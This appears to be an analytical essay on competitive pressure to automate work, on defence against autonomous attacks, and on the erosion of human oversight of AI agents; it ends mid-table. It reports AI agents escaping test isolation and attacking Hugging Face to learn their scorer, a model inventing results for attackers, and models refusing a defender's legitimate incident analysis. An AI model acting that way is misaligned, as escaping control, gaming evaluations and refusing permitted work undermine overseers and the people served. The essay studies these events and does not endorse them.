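A promise to keep dispatchers is unreliable if each freight company earns more by breaking it. Two economics papers reach different conclusions about whether each company always would. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find that each firm does best by replacing many of its workers, whatever its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) find that an economy can be stable with or without human teams, and that one small firm switching doesn't move the economy from one state to the other.

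Both papers are preprints about consumer demand. Workers are also customers, so layoffs shrink the market that every firm sells to. Neither paper covers whether a firm might lose control of its AI or gain power over others, so they bear on whether rivals copy a defector but not on whether the defector comes to dominate its rivals. Both use "automating" to mean replacing workers, which differs slightly from removing human approval, since a firm could dismiss most of its staff and still have the rest approve every decision.

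### A reason to automate that doesn't depend on rivals

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas imagine identical firms that each decide, once and at the same time, how many of their jobs to give to AI. The AI does each job as well as a person would, and the firms share their customers' spending equally. The model uses these symbols:

- **N** is the number of firms, and **α** is the share of its jobs that a firm automates.
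- **w** is the wage for a job and **c** is the cost of having AI do it, so automating the job saves **s** = w − c.
- **k** measures how quickly jobs get harder to automate. Automating a share α costs kα²/2 for each job the firm started with.
- **λ** is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products, and **η** is the share of a dismissed worker's income that a new job or benefits replace.
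- **ℓ** = λ(1 − η)w is the spending that the firms lose for each job automated.

A firm that automates one more job keeps the whole saving s. The lost spending ℓ is spread over all N firms, so the firm itself bears only ℓ/N. It continues until the difficulty of automating the next job uses up the rest of the saving, which happens at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost spending and automate a share (s − ℓ)/k of their jobs. Competition therefore raises that share by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

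Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same job for 0.3, so s = 0.7. Workers spend half their income at these firms and recover 30 per cent of any lost wages, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With k = 1 and five firms, each automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63 per cent of its jobs. The firms' joint profit would be highest at 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent, which is also where a monopolist would stop, because it would bear the whole loss of spending. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70 per cent.

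The model's profit formula gives each firm the following gains over a market with no automation, in hundredths of a wage per original job.

| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 6.1 | −1.7 |
| **Firm automates 63%** | 10.0 | 2.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a firm's decision to automate doesn't depend on whether other firms have done so, because their layoffs reduce its profits by the same amount whether or not it automates.

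Cheaper AI raises both percentages equally until one reaches 100. If AI also produces more than a person in the same job, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals. Their gains cancel out, and the gap widens between how much the firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group.

The joint optimum is best for the owners, but it still removes more than a third of the jobs. In this example, a planner would choose no automation only if they weighted workers' income at least half as heavily as profits.

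The result also depends on workers buying much of what their own industry sells, but dispatchers buy little freight. If they spent 1 per cent of their income on it, the five companies would automate about 70 per cent of jobs, and their joint optimum would be about 69 per cent. The "sector" in the model therefore makes more sense as a whole local economy. In a narrow trade, the saving on wages would be enough for the companies to remove most of the dispatchers, even if they made the decision jointly.

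### Why agreements fail and a tax works

If all five firms agreed to stop at 35 per cent, any one of them could raise its gain from 6.1 to 10.0 by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals can't see how much of a firm's work AI is doing, and that each firm does too little damage to be worth negotiating with. They also think automation is hard to reverse, so retaliating later would not undo it.

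A binding agreement could survive if one of the five firms refused to join. The four members, maximising their combined profit, would automate 42 per cent of jobs, while the holdout would automate 63 per cent. By the same profit formula, each member would gain 4.4, twice as much as with no agreement. But the holdout would gain 8.1, so every firm would prefer to be the holdout.

A tax on each automated job would change the firms' decisions. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms, which is 0.28 per job in the example. After the tax, a firm saves 0.42 on each job before its own 0.07 share of the lost spending, and stops automating at 35 per cent. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each earns what it would have earned under a perfect agreement. A proportional tax on profits would not work, because the choice that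 maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards. A universal basic income would help people who lost their jobs but would leave the firms' decisions unchanged.

Tax officials can demand payroll and purchasing records that a firm's rivals never see. However, if only one country taxed automation, the work might move abroad. Governments also have little experience with such taxes. South Korea's policy, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the first "robot tax", worked through a tax credit for investment in automation, not a charge on each job.

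### An economy that can settle either way

Banerjee and Wang start from the way firms pay for AI. A law office can rent AI as orders arrive and stop paying when they dry up, but it has to pay a human team in quiet months too. In return, the team earns more from each extra customer, because people can tailor the service, check it and answer for it. A firm therefore gains from keeping its full team if

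κM > dW

M is what customers spend, and κ is the extra profit that a full team earns on each unit of that spending. W is the team's wage bill, and d is the share of the team that an automated firm dismisses. Part of M comes from wages, so each firm has more reason to keep its team when other firms keep theirs.

In the paper's main example, a full team's wage bill is 1, and M is 2.61 if every firm keeps its team. Each dollar of wages adds 61 cents to local spending. The 2.61 comes from American census data on professional services, while κ is set to 0.15 only for illustration. With wages fixed, the example has three regions.

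| Share of the team dismissed by automating (d) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 36% | Every firm keeps its team |
| 36% to 39% | Either all firms keep their teams or all automate |
| Above 39% | Every firm automates |

At d = 37.5 per cent, a firm surrounded by full teams earns an extra 0.392 from its own people and pays an extra 0.375 for them, so it keeps them. If all the other firms have automated, spending falls to 2.38 and the extra earnings fall to 0.357, which is less than the 0.375 a team costs, so the firm has no reason to rebuild its own. Keeping a team and automating are equally profitable when 52 per cent of firms have full teams. This is the tipping share, x*. Above it, firms that reconsider their choice keep or rebuild their teams, and below it they automate.

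One small firm can't make the rest of this economy automate by replacing its own workers with AI. In a town with 100 such firms, this would reduce spending by less than 0.1 per cent. The firm would earn slightly less than its neighbours, and another firm would gain by automating only after 49 had done so. This makes the situation a stag hunt, in which each firm does best to keep its workers as long as enough others do. The result would not hold in a place where one employer paid half the wages, because the model assumes that every firm is too small to affect the market.

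The middle region is also narrow, and it shrinks further if wages fall as firms automate. Lower wages make human teams cheaper to keep, but they also reduce spending. In the paper's strongest version of this effect, the region runs only from 37.9 to 39.2 per cent. For most values of d, the economy therefore has only one possible outcome.

#### How better AI starts a cascade

AI that works better without people raises the profits of automated firms, which lowers κ. As κ falls, the tipping share rises steeply. These values come from the paper's formula with d = 37.5 per cent.

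| Human team's extra profit per unit of spending (κ) | Tipping share (x*) |
|---|---|
| 0.155 | 17% |
| 0.150 | 52% |
| 0.146 | 82% |
| 0.144 | 97% |
| Below about 0.1437 | Every firm automates |

Suppose 80 per cent of firms still have full teams. At κ = 0.150, the others would gradually rebuild theirs. If κ falls to 0.146, the tipping share rises above 80 per cent, and the next firms to reorganise choose automation. Their layoffs reduce spending, which gives more firms a reason to automate. This continues even if AI stops improving.

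Expectations could start a cascade sooner. If firms can reorganise about every two years, discount future profits at 5 per cent a year and pay nothing to switch, the paper's formulas allow a self-fulfilling cascade while up to 99 per cent of firms still have their teams. They also allow a self-fulfilling recovery when as few as 8 per cent do. Switching costs make both less likely. The range from 8 to 99 per cent, where either is possible, would disappear if dismissing a team and later rebuilding it cost more than about a third of a year's payroll in total.

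The expectations a prominent defector creates might therefore matter more than the wages it stops paying. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that when the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion".

A cascade in this model is also cheaper to reverse than over-automation in the other model. After full automation, a subsidy slightly above 1.8 per cent of a full team's payroll would be enough for firms to rebuild their teams. The government could withdraw it once more than 52 per cent of firms had rebuilt, but would have to continue it for longer if firms still expected their rivals to automate again.

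### The assumption that divides the models

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, losing customers hurts firms with and without human workers equally, so rivals' layoffs don't affect the choice between people and AI. In Banerjee and Wang's model, it hurts firms with human workers more, because κ is positive, so enough layoffs elsewhere can make keeping a team unprofitable. If κ were zero or negative, automation would be the better choice in their model too, whatever other firms did.

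Whether competing firms can keep their workers probably depends on the trade. A customer may pay more for a human lawyer who takes responsibility for a contract, but is unlikely to care whether a person or an AI booked a lorry. Banerjee and Wang show that automation in trades like freight booking could reduce local wages enough to start a cascade in trades where people still add value.

The best evidence on κ is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI raised productivity mainly through innovation and demand. That fits a world in which people with AI win more business, but the survey did not compare them with AI working alone.

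### What firms have done so far

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts total announced cuts 41 per cent below the same period of 2025. AI's share rose to 28 per cent in November, and *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI too.

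The job cuts attributed to AI amount to less than one in a thousand American jobs. The total also counts announced cuts, not actual dismissals, and an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak.

Broader surveys show little change in employment. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expected cuts while smaller ones expected modest gains. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large fall in headcount at big American companies up to 2025, though firms may have cut some roles while hiring for others.

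Some firms that replaced people have changed their minds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, and reversed the decision in August. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles They Thought Robots*, the staff union said calls were increasing and the bank was asking people to work overtime. The payments company Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too much on a chatbot. It still uses AI for routine enquiries.

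Ford is a less clear case. Over three years, it hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools disappointed, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* points out that Ford never claimed to have dismissed them all because of AI.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 per cent of about 2,000 American hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role because of AI and later refilled it. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and its figure is the share of managers who reported a reversal, not the share of AI layoffs that companies reversed. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that, according to payroll records, about 5.3 per cent of laid-off workers at 142 companies returned to their old employer. That rate covers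 layoffs for any reason and excludes jobs refilled by someone new.

Cutting staff doesn't reliably benefit even the firm that does it. A Gartner survey of 350 large organisations found that about 80 per cent had cut staff as part of their AI plans, but that those that cut more generally did no better financially, according to IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*. Firms already in trouble may have cut the most, which would hide some of the benefit.

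These reversals fit either model. Klarna's customers may have valued human service, as Banerjee and Wang assume. But a firm in the other model would also rehire if it had underestimated k, the difficulty of automating further jobs, regardless of its customers' wages. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, which weakens the claim that firms can't punish a defector later because automation is too hard to undo.

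Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, but they acknowledge that layoffs haven't yet reached the necessary scale. A town where one large employer has just replaced much of its staff might provide an earlier test. If Banerjee and Wang are right, local law offices and design studios should become more likely to automate as their customers lose wages. In the simplest version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, those firms would earn less but automate no more than before.

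## Whether defenders must automate too

A single defector could most easily force everyone else to automate by attacking them. A law office that keeps its people while others automate may lose some profit each year, but a state whose air-defence officers react too slowly may lose a power station in one night. If the attacker lets its AI act without approval, and the attack moves too fast for people to approve a response, the defender hands the response to its own AI. The augmentation world then ends, even if everyone except the attacker wanted to keep it.

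| Step in the claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The attacker's AI acts alone, so it attacks faster or in more places at once. | The AI makes too many mistakes, or the attacker wants people to choose the targets. |
| The attack does its damage before a person can approve a response. | The attack takes hours, or the damage is easy to undo. |
| The defender has no other protection. | Hardened software, spare capacity or an automatic pause removes the need for a fast response. |
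| The defender lets its AI respond without approval. | The AI may only block, isolate or intercept. |
| This permission spreads until people no longer make the important decisions. | Law, cost or fear of escalation keeps people in charge of striking back. |

Defenders gave up augmentation in the strict sense long ago. Spam filters and firewalls block millions of messages and connections without human approval, and few people regard this as a loss of human control. The need for defenders to automate threatens a balanced augmentation world mainly if it leads to such a loss.

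### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

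Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents carried out over four and a half days. A daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have approved a separate response to each.

But slow approval doesn't seem to be why the attack got so far. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but the company gave them too low a priority and did not connect them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring eventually connected the warnings and exposed the attack. The security team then cut off network access, and the recorded actions stopped. AI agents analysed the log in hours, which would usually have taken days.

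Detection and investigation were therefore largely automated, while people contained the attack and repaired the damage. Hugging Face later tightened its access controls and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, even at weekends. Both changes are compatible with keeping people in charge.

OpenAI's staff had time to stop the test earlier but made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. A rule that automatically halted any test showing such activity might have prevented both the attack and the training pauses that followed. The incident is better evidence for automatically halting a company's own systems than for using AI that fights back.

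*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents only simulated their destructive commands to the company's cloud systems. An attacker that wanted to delete data would have left responders much less time and could have done more harm.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting suitable tools. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. A smaller company without spare computing power might have struggled to do this, so some defenders can fall behind others even if none of them replaces its staff with AI.

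### What autonomous attackers can do

An attacker can gain much of the benefit of autonomy while keeping some people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The errors that make autonomy expensive for a freight company can also slow a spy. Claude invented some results, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

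*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes another campaign, in which one operator used two AI systems against nine government targets over about seven weeks. Both cases suggest that defenders can face larger attacks before anyone fully replaces people with AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how quickly they are improving at cybersecurity tasks, using an 80 per cent time horizon like METR's. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time for this horizon fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The estimate depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could not measure their limits.

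AISI also built simulated company networks. The early networks had no active defences, but the hardest, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

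This is strong evidence that AI can attack without human help, but weaker evidence that defenders must take humans out of their response. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a security team that noticed the attack in its first few hours would have had time to discuss its response. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

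The low cost may matter more than the speed. The median run cost $168, so an attacker could try a thousand similar networks for about $168,000. Most real attempts might fail, but defenders would still have to sort through far more alerts. They could hire more analysts or automate the sorting, the same choice the freight company faced when its tenders multiplied.

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

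Some physical attacks leave no time for human approval. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may appear on a ship's radar about 25 kilometres away, 83 seconds before it hits. If other defences miss it, the ship's last gun may have to stop it in the final 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. The American Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at such a missile by itself once the crew has switched on its automatic mode.

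These weapons have hit friendly forces. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and its operators had little time to question the classification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

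Leaving the weapon off can be worse. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby. Human approval doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. A year later the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

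Defenders therefore have to automate the last few seconds before a missile hits. It is less certain that they must when the attack is slower. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against Russian attack drones that fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, or 3 kilometres a minute, which is usually slow enough for a crew to choose a target. A pilot often flies the interceptor by video link, though on some models software steers the final approach.

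The harder problem is the number of drones in an attack. Ukraine's air force counted about 800 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. If each interception took a pilot 15 minutes and the raid lasted four hours, stopping all of them would need at least 50 pilots, even if none missed and every pilot was always in the right place. Software that let one pilot direct four interceptors at once would reduce that minimum to 13. The pilot could still approve each target while the software flew the interceptors, so this kind of automation needn't remove the human decision.

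### Blocking without striking back

A defender can automate responses that are cheap to reverse and keep people for the rest. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage that an immediate response prevents, and B the harm from responding to a false alarm. An automatic response is worthwhile if pD > (1 − p)B, which means that

p > B / (B + D)

Suppose a company can isolate a server at a cost of $2,000 in lost service, and that if an attack is real, waiting for a person would allow another $100,000 of damage. The company should isolate the server automatically if the alert has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being real. Suppose instead that its system could disable the computer the attack seems to come from, and that disabling an innocent hospital's computer would cause $50 million of harm. For the same benefit, the chance that the system has the right target would need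 to be more than 99.8 per cent.

Hugging Face would have found it hard to be that sure. The agents worked through public services, stolen login details and a program that another company's customer was running. An automatic counter-attack could have hit any of the bystanders involved, and when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know whose AI was responsible. Some responses fall between defence and counter-attack. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Collecting evidence this way does far less harm than disabling a machine, but a defender may need permission to do it.

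Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes judging each automated action by its consequences, reversibility and urgency, how well a check can confirm it, and how exposed it is to manipulation. Isolating a server usually does well on most of these criteria, but it is vulnerable to manipulation because an attacker could trigger false alarms to make the company shut down its own services. Requiring human approval after the system has isolated a set number of servers would reduce that risk, but might let through a fast attack on many servers.

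### Prevention that needs no fast reaction

A defender needs to react quickly only if the attack can do serious damage quickly. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access, fix flaws within hours and practise isolating and restoring their systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new and said the results didn't show that AI could evade a capable security team.

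AI can help with this work before an attack begins. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, autonomous AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Ghanem puts the average cost at about $152 per task. A person can review a repair before the company installs it, though a deadline of hours leaves less time to do so.

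Automatic repair may fail if the AI that checks the software has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake in a given situation and t the chance that the checker misses it. Ghanem gives the average rate of mistakes that escape both as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when both tend to fail in the same situations. For example, suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10 per cent of programs and a checker misses 20 per cent of mistakes in general. If their failures were independent, 2 per cent of programs would contain a mistake that the checker missed. If the checker missed 60 per cent of this AI's mistakes, the figure would be 6 per cent. Either a person or a different kind of software could provide a check that fails independently of the AI. Ghanem argues that people are still needed to decide what the software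 should do, to take responsibility and to stop it as a last resort.

Circuit breakers are another way to gain time. Stock exchanges, for example, can automatically halt trading to give people time to think. A bank could similarly delay unusually large transfers for an hour. Nuclear powers spend much more money to gain time, by keeping missiles on submarines that an enemy can't easily find. A government that could still retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch in response to a radar warning.

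Prevention can't cover everything, because a ship can't pause an incoming missile and a hospital can't disconnect every system. Attackers may also gain new abilities faster than defenders replace old equipment. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. A later comparison found a smaller gap. Keeping a dangerous model private may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare.

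### Whether the exception stays narrow

The history of automatic ship defence is fairly encouraging. Navies have used the Phalanx gun for more than 40 years, and they still don't let a ship decide by itself to bomb the airfield an attack came from. The gun's short range limits what it can do, and its usual target is a missile with nobody on board.

Even so, the exception has widened. In 2005 the United States began using a land version of Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Patriot extended automatic defence to a much longer range, where friendly aircraft also fly. A 2012 Pentagon directive exempted supervised automatic defences of bases and crewed vehicles from a special review by senior officials, and a 2023 revision added defences of uncrewed vehicles and ships. That revision weakened the original justification for the exception, which was to save the lives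 of the people on board.

Even a narrow permission to act automatically can also have wide effects. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software protected only the machines of CrowdStrike's customers, but the crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. If many companies relied on the same AI to isolate infected servers, one mistake could cause similar disruption even if the AI never launched a counter-attack.

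The exception is most likely to hold where its limit is physical or easy to state, such as a gun's range or the edge of a company's own network. Better interceptors will make that limit harder to keep. A state that can shoot down missiles over its own territory may find it cheaper to destroy the launchers across the border before they fire again. If two neighbours automated that decision, one false alarm could start a war that neither government had chosen.

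## How oversight erodes without a decision to end it

Erosion is the gradual loss of real human oversight without any single decision to end it. Suppose a freight company keeps its dispatchers and its approval button, but its AI makes so few mistakes that the dispatchers gradually stop reading the quotes. After two years the AI is in effect booking lorries by itself, and nobody could say when this began or who chose it. By contrast, a company that defects by dismissing its dispatchers does so on a particular day, because somebody decided it should. Several causes of erosion also get stronger as AI gets better.

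### Watching a system that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the work they understand and leave a person to watch for failures. But even a motivated operator can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

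Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey surveyed later experiments in 2010. In a well-known one, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about 80 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. This complacency appeared when people were doing other tasks at the same time, as most reviewers are. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice didn't eliminate it.

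Better AI can make human reviewers worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability. According to Ethan Mollick, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Supervisors may not discover that they have misjudged the machine. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people never learn whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they don't experiment enough.

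### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best recent measurements, because their makers can record each approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used to ask its user for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. They seem to have read the plans more closely than the requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

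Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands. Their catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding their review to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by about half a percentage point.

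Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was dropping human approval as the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. Still, a catch rate of 5 per cent would change the freight company's calculation. A dispatcher who caught 60 per cent of errors saved it $60 a booking at a cost of $35. One who caught 5 per cent would save it only $5. Once a reviewer has stopped checking carefully, the owner has a good reason to dismiss them, so erosion of oversight can lead to a later defection.

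*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more problems. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, who were not a representative sample.

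#### How settings change with experience

Users can also turn off the requests. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By mid-2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users usually make these choices to avoid an interruption, without deciding to end oversight.

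Anthropic interprets the trend more favourably. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of turns, or stretches of autonomous work, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from approving every step (being "in the loop") to watching the work and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop"), which could still be good supervision.

Among companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

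None of these studies timed individual approvals, so the nearest evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time checking suggestions from Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Time is scarce because an agent can ask for hundreds of decisions a day, and 200 requests at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

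### Why a manager may let skills fade

Even an attentive reviewer may no longer have the skill to find errors. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After the clinics introduced the AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

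One might expect a manager who foresaw this to prevent it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show why the manager may not. In their model, a worker with skill S uses AI for a share u of the work and produces

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β measures how much its contribution depends on the worker's skill, and γ captures how each further use adds less value. Skill grows with practice and fades without it at speed κ, eventually settling at S̄(1 − u), where S̄ is the worker's full potential. The manager discounts the future at rate δ.

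When β is 1, the manager adopts AI even though it leaves the worker less productive in the long run if

κS̄/(δ + κ) < α ≤ (2δ + κ)S̄/(δ + κ)

Below this range the manager doesn't use AI at all. Above it, AI adds enough to make up for the lost skill permanently.

With S̄ and γ at 1, κ at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the range is 0.75 to 1.25. If α is 1, then under the formulas the manager should use AI for 12.5 per cent of the work. Output immediately rises by 11 per cent, stays above its original level for about seven years and ends up 1.6 per cent below it. The early gains outweigh the later losses for a manager who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and one who leaves within seven years never sees the loss.

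Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker would have been better off over a career if nobody had adopted the AI. This can't happen if workers choose how much AI to use and the model includes everything they value, but it can if a manager chooses and is more impatient than the worker or ignores what the skill is worth outside the job. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years uses AI for 26 per cent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 per cent. The worker's skill then settles at about 75 per cent of its potential instead of 86 per cent.

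The model measures output, not how many errors a reviewer catches. A small loss of output could hide a larger loss of oversight, because a reviewer's fading skill may not show until the AI fails. Caosun and Aral also hold β fixed, but they expect it to fall as users engage less with the AI's work. They therefore think the model may understate the problem.

### Juniors who never learn the work

Experienced reviewers eventually retire, and their successors usually learn the job by doing the routine work that AI takes over first. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise comes from education combined with practice, and declines over time. Because education can't fully replace practice, expertise stops growing if juniors do no real work and have no realistic simulation of it. If a profession lost 5 per cent of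 its expertise each year and replaced none, half would be gone in about 14 years.

Senior staff may speed up the erosion of oversight when they correct an AI, because each correction can become training data for a system that needs less correction. An expert who refuses to help gains little, because a competitor can sell similar knowledge. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma among experts.

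They think simulated practice could fill the gap, as flight simulators do for pilots. But a junior dispatcher used to cover part of the cost of training by booking lorries. A company would have to pay for simulated practice that earns nothing, and might then lose the trained dispatcher to a rival. They cite falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that the problem has begun, though employers may also have hired fewer juniors for other reasons.

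### The price of attention

A company could pay its reviewers to stay alert. In 2025 the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, because someone who checks nothing will still submit nearly perfect work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes this result. If the AI makes an error with probability p and the reviewer earns a fixed bonus for each correct result, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort rises at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated rewards for accuracy can slow this rise but can't stop it.

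Suppose a dispatcher who makes an effort e catches a share e of the errors, and the effort is worth e² dollars to the dispatcher. With a bonus of R dollars for each correct booking, the dispatcher's expected gain is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²

This is highest at e = pR/2. To get the dispatcher to catch 60 per cent of errors, the company must set R at 1.2/p.

| AI error rate (p) | Bonus for each correct booking |
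|---|---|
| 1% | $120 |
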